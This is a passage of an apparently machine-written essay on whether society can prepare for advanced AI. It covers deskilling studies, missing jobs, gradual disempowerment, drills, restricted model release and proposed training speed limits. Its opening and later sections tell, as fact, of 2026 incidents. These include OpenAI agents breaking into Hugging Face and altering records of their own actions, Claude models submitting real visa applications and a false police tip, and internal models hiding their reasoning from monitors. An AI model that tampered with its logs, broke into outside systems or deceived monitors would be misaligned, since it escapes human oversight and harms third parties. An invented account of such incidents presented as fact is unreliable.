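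OpenAI already had software that could read the agents' reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had therefore learned too little from the earlier, smaller incidents, much as NASA had from the shuttles' damaged seals. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its own agents were responsible.

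### What changed after the attack

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It isolated its tests more strictly and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers searched their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had noticed or disclosed.

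The next table draws on Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 American states | Asked OpenAI to keep all records of the incident |
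| September | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation and demanded documents |
| 26–28 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of another |
| Early October | A new White House task force | Told developers to disclose incidents immediately |
| Mid-October | Three federal agencies | Published guidance on handling incidents |

The federal guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. Hoefer points out that the definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, and that the guidance also covers near misses. Companies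 that followed it would therefore have to treat an event like the one in May as a warning, but all ten of its practices are voluntary.

The incident exposed gaps in existing laws. California already required developers to report serious incidents, but officials said this one fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

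Dempsey warns that a lot of the activity may be "churn", though he thinks some of it could have real force. Matias and Zhang worry instead that rules for the largest developers will leave out everyone else. In June, researchers in Toronto had shown that freely available models could run a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Some of this work began before the incident, as the Swiss foresters' work did before the flood of 1868. The standards agency NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, after a federal directive from the year before (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). The incident probably made the guidance more urgent and influenced its content.

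OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and did not intend to. The episode is therefore evidence that institutions can learn from an accident, but it is little evidence of whether releasing AI to the public prepares them. It also weakens the case that keeping a model inside a company protects outsiders from it.

### How long it takes to notice

By September 2026, Anthropic had also reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Hoefer describes more that it disclosed in October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real one and over several months submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

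Another model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. Similarly, Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a public health-statistics website in June. Nobody can learn from an incident until somebody notices it, and within three months a developer may have released another model or two.

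Companies only began looking hard for incidents after July, so the growing number of reports could reflect better detection, which is a gain in capacity, rather than more dangerous AI. To tell the two apart, someone would have to search equally hard in each period and compare the number of incidents with the amount of work agents did.

Candour is also risky for the companies. Hoefer notes that a frank report helps engineers prevent the next incident, but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and AI developers may need similar protection if they are to report near misses promptly.

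Future incidents may also be harder to detect. The agents in July spent considerable effort on ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

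### Doctors who went back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how doctors' unaided performance changed after four Polish centres began using such a system.

In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they used AI only on some days, and on the days without it they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suspect that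 the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were paying less attention without it.

This was a before-and-after comparison, with no similar centres that did without AI. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. AI usually raises the detection rate in randomised trials, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients. The study justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that three months of AI makes doctors worse.

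If the effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. A hospital whose AI system never fails might lose nothing. But a system that works nearly all the time is like a levee, because it deprives people of the regular practice they need to cope when it fails.

### Students who lose their chatbot

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four maths lessons, the pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes. They then took an exam without any help.

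| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers, which were wrong about half the time. The tutor version had the correct solutions and gave hints that teachers had written. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less. They and their teachers would have misjudged their learning because of their good practice scores, much as the joiner misjudged the noise of the saw after getting used to it.

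Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (early 2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who let it write the code. That comparison was not randomised, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

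AI can also teach well. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class. The harm therefore seems to come from letting AI do the work that students would have learned from. All these experiments were short, and none tested whether people catch up later or learn to use the tools more wisely.

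A society can lose a skill without losing capacity. Most people can no longer shoe a horse, and cities are no less safe for it. The skills that matter most here are those people need to check an AI system's work or carry on when it fails.

### The jobs that nobody got

People also acquire skills by being hired. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

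The report names AI as a possible cause, but its design cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had reorganised anything around AI. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firm.

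Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners first, although the slump in technology hiring also hurt the young programmers in the exposed group.

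If AI is leading firms to hire fewer trainees, some of the damage will not appear for years. An accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees saves money at once and still has plenty of senior accountants to check the AI's work, but in 15 years it may have very few. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors do the training, so the profession could run short of senior accountants even if every firm saw the problem coming.

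### Losing influence one step at a time

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extend this kind of worry to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control over their future without any AI system rebelling and without any single step that looks alarming. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on ideas.
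2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another.
3. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors.
4. As institutions come to depend less on people, strikes, votes and boycotts lose force, and institutions increasingly serve other ends, such as their own growth.
5. Losses in one area weaken the defences in others. For example, firms that hardly need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

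The closest existing parallel is the oil state. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, though political scientists disagree about how much oil itself causes this.

One serious objection is that people's influence doesn't depend only on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, but they are among the most powerful voters in many democracies because laws and elections protect them. However, pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's labour and taxes. Nobody knows how well those protections would last in a state that depended on hardly anyone's labour or taxes.

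Another reply is that AI could strengthen people's influence. If AI systems reliably do what people ask, everyone could have an adviser and advocate who is always available, and the owners of automated firms would still decide what those firms do. That would help, but most people own few shares, and an adviser cannot remove competitive pressure. A manager whose AI warns her against replacing her staff may still have to do so if every rival replaces theirs.

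The third reply is that people would notice and react. Mass unemployment is hard to miss, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, voters will have decades to act. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that people may object only after they have lost the means to do anything about it. Even so, the third reply weakens the claim that no step would cause alarm.

Kulveit's first three steps already happen to some extent. There is much less evidence for the last two, and the conclusion that the loss would be permanent is speculative. Researchers could look for early signs, such as a falling share of tax revenue from wages, or officials who can no longer explain decisions an AI system drafted. They would need to start soon and keep the first measurements, because people tend to judge a slow change against the recent past, as Americans do with the weather.

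### Is public concern a form of capacity?

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in all of them more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

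In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous, although chatbots are widely available in all four regions. Exposure alone doesn't explain this concern, which may depend more on what people expect AI to do to their jobs and how much they trust their government to handle it.

Concern gives people a reason to prepare, but they also need to know what to do and have the means to do it. In the experiments on misinformation, reminding people of the threat barely helped unless someone also explained the trick again. Worrying about AI fraud doesn't make a man safer until he takes a step such as agreeing on a password with his family for calls that ask for money.

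Concern about a hazard can make it easier to pass a law, but only if someone has already drafted one, as organised groups had before the Swiss flood reforms. The concern may also fade, as governments' worry about influenza did after 2009.

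## Can society be prepared without being fully exposed?

People can sometimes get the benefit of exposure to a hazard without facing the hazard itself, as they did when vaccination replaced variolation. For AI, the main substitutes for full exposure are running drills, giving selected defenders access to a system first, and slowing development. Weaknesses found this way are often harder to fix than to find, and many organisations fail to fix them.

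| Option | What people can learn | Who learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Where their plans break down | Those who take part | They rehearse the wrong event |
| Restricted release | Which real weaknesses a system can find | Selected firms and testers | The system escapes control, or everyone else stays unprotected |
| Slower development | Nothing by itself, but they have longer to learn from existing systems | Whoever uses the time | Nobody uses it, or a less careful rival catches up |
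| Public release | How a system behaves with every kind of user | Potentially everyone | It harms people who never agreed to take part |

### What drills teach

The tsunami of March 2011 killed about 1,000 people in the Japanese city of Kamaishi, but nearly all of its roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived. For several years, the engineer Toshitaka Katada had helped the schools practise evacuating and taught pupils not to trust the official flood map. One junior high school stood outside the danger zone on that map. Its pupils ran to the refuge they had practised reaching, saw that it was unsafe, and went further uphill, taking younger children with them.

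Many adults in the same district went to a disaster-prevention centre. It was not an official tsunami refuge, but residents had used it in a drill eight days earlier because older people could reach it more easily than the hill. The water filled the building and killed an estimated 160 people.

Both groups did roughly what they had practised. The pupils had learned to keep climbing, which works for a tsunami of any size, while the adults had learned to go to a particular building. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two drills, since the pupils were young, fit and already together with their teachers, but it does show that a drill can teach people to do something fatal.

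Fake phishing emails are a drill that researchers can test properly. In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues sent ten rounds of them to about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Only some of those who clicked were shown training. The training lowered the share who failed later tests by less than two percentage points. In about three-quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page.

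Organisations can also learn the right lesson and not act on it. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS and then a severe influenza pandemic. After the second exercise, called Cygnus, they concluded that the country was not ready and made 22 recommendations. By June 2020 they had completed eight, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Cygnus was still useful where officials followed it up, and their work after the exercise included the draft bill behind the Coronavirus Act.

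There is little evidence that drills improve real responses. In a 2017 review of exercises for health emergencies, Skryabina and colleagues found that participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, but few studies had tracked how they did in a real emergency. Drills are probably most useful for maintaining skills people already have. For example, a hospital concerned about doctors relying on AI could schedule regular days without it. This would pose little risk to anyone if the hospital chose the cases carefully.

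### Giving defenders the model first

Unlike a drill, restricted release gives people contact with the real system. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from using it. It gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several other partners, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

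Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the early results. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can inspect and reuse such software, and volunteers often maintain it. The table tracks the serious flaws in these projects up to 22 May.

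| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The rows don't nest exactly, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked first.)

Maintainers had not fixed flaws as fast as they were discovered. They had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic puts the average repair time at two weeks, but that average leaves out the slow repairs if it covers only flaws already fixed.

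Some of the shortfall was due to timing, because software companies conventionally allow 90 days before they disclose a flaw, and much of that period remained. Anthropic had probably also missed some patches that came without a public notice, but it accepts that the backlog was real. Meanwhile, business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were mostly fixing their own code with paid staff, so they didn't have to persuade volunteers to do it.

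In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputes the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He thinks there is "something fishy" about data in which almost nothing has been patched, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but withholding them means outsiders have to take most of the numbers on trust.

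Even so, this is a good example of separating the lesson from the hazard, because Mozilla learned where Firefox was weak without a criminal breaking into it. But the lessons went to large firms first. A small clinic benefits only after its suppliers have written patches and it has installed them, and until then each published patch shows attackers where to look. In October, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for.

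### How long does the head start last?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this head start an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available.

The buffer is temporary because the cost of an ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. If an ability costs $100 million to build at first and the cost falls tenfold each year, it costs $100,000 three years later. Permanently keeping the ability from criminals would mean monitoring more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of uranium.

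She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Suppose developers discover in January that their best model can help a novice attack a water company, and that free, downloadable models will be able to do the same by the following January. Water companies then have 12 months to prepare. If they need 15, developers could hold back the downloadable models for another three months, or testers could forecast the ability three months earlier. The second option costs less and restricts nobody, but it depends on good forecasts.

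Many of the preparations Toner would make with the time don't involve using AI. Her examples include planning for recovery from a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, none of which requires exposing the public to the dangerous model first.

The buffer may still be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive together. Toner also leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI system. A buffer against misuse begins when a developer builds the model and ends when criminals get it. But a model that might act against its own developer is dangerous as soon as it is built, so society has no time to prepare unless somebody delays building it or limits how it is used.

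### Buying time at the source

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by controlling huge numbers of infected computers.

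Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their dangers then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that "even an extra year or two" of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is partly an argument for exposure, since somebody has to work with a capable model to learn from it, but researchers can do that work.

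He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, sets out principles for a law. They include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Under this limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

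Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

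### Fourteen days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put a similar question to the same group's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

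| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland's figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and he assumes that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay has even less effect in his model. It delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

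The delays are short because the company continues its research during each wait, using its previous model, which is only a little worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a rougher calculation that favours Anthropic by assuming that nothing happens during each wait. He supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, so six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

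Lifland is more welcoming, but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

The 14-day wait would gain far less than the extra year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. Even the 60-day version would gain about four months, if the model is roughly right. That would help an organisation that is behind on its software patches, but it would make little difference to a school system that needs four years to change what it teaches.

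Competition explains some of the caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) also cites investor pressure, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month. A law binding every American company would remove part of this problem, which is a good reason to want one. Lifland sees some value in Anthropic practising the technique, and a short trial could reveal loopholes before anyone relies on a longer delay.

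Developers could also use the delay for safety testing, as annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, and could then use the model only for safety tests for 10 days, a period that might rise to 90. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, because it would slow progress at once, but they would ideally combine it with a lag.

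### Should the public get the model before its successor does?

If companies keep their best models to themselves, the public falls further behind what AI can do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wants to prevent this by changing Amodei's waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

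Otherwise, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions and products, none of which helps build the next one. New releases may also become unpopular as they threaten more jobs. And selling access matters less to a company that expects far greater profits from reaching superintelligence first. According to a leaked investor letter that Patel cites, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*).

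Patel thinks his rule would alert the public and governments, help developers find faults, and stop one company from gaining too much power. His argument is the strongest case for public exposure as a safeguard, because it does not assume that people will adapt merely by using chatbots, and under his rule they would at least know what was coming.

The obvious objection is that the models may be too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Staff were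 debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some people inside and outside the companies wanted them to stop training new models.

Patel answers that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly can't trust it to build the next model. He compares keeping the model internal to deciding a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. If monitors can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of agents quietly sabotaging the training of its successor. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

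This argument works well against keeping an uncontrollable model for internal research, but less well as an argument for release, because some dangers come from the user. A company's own researchers are not trying to make bioweapons, but a few of the millions of people who use a public chatbot may be, and one of them may find a way past the safeguards. A model could therefore be too dangerous for the public but acceptable in a closely watched laboratory. Patel would let companies build safeguards first, but if the employees are right, good enough safeguards may not exist yet. His rule would then stop companies from using the model for research, which may be the rule's best feature.

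A society can also be exposed without being prepared. AdamYedidia supports the proposal but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident shows that a model is safe to use for building its successor. People mostly ask a model for recipes, code and advice. They don't give it control of a data centre, so it has no chance to misbehave there.

The public can learn that a model exists without using it. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anyone who read about the proof learned something important about hidden progress without gaining the means to misuse the model. Outside evaluators could regularly provide the same kind of information, including about failures that a company would rather not announce. But they can do this only if companies let them publish, and Anthropic's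 redactions to METR's assessment show that companies may refuse.
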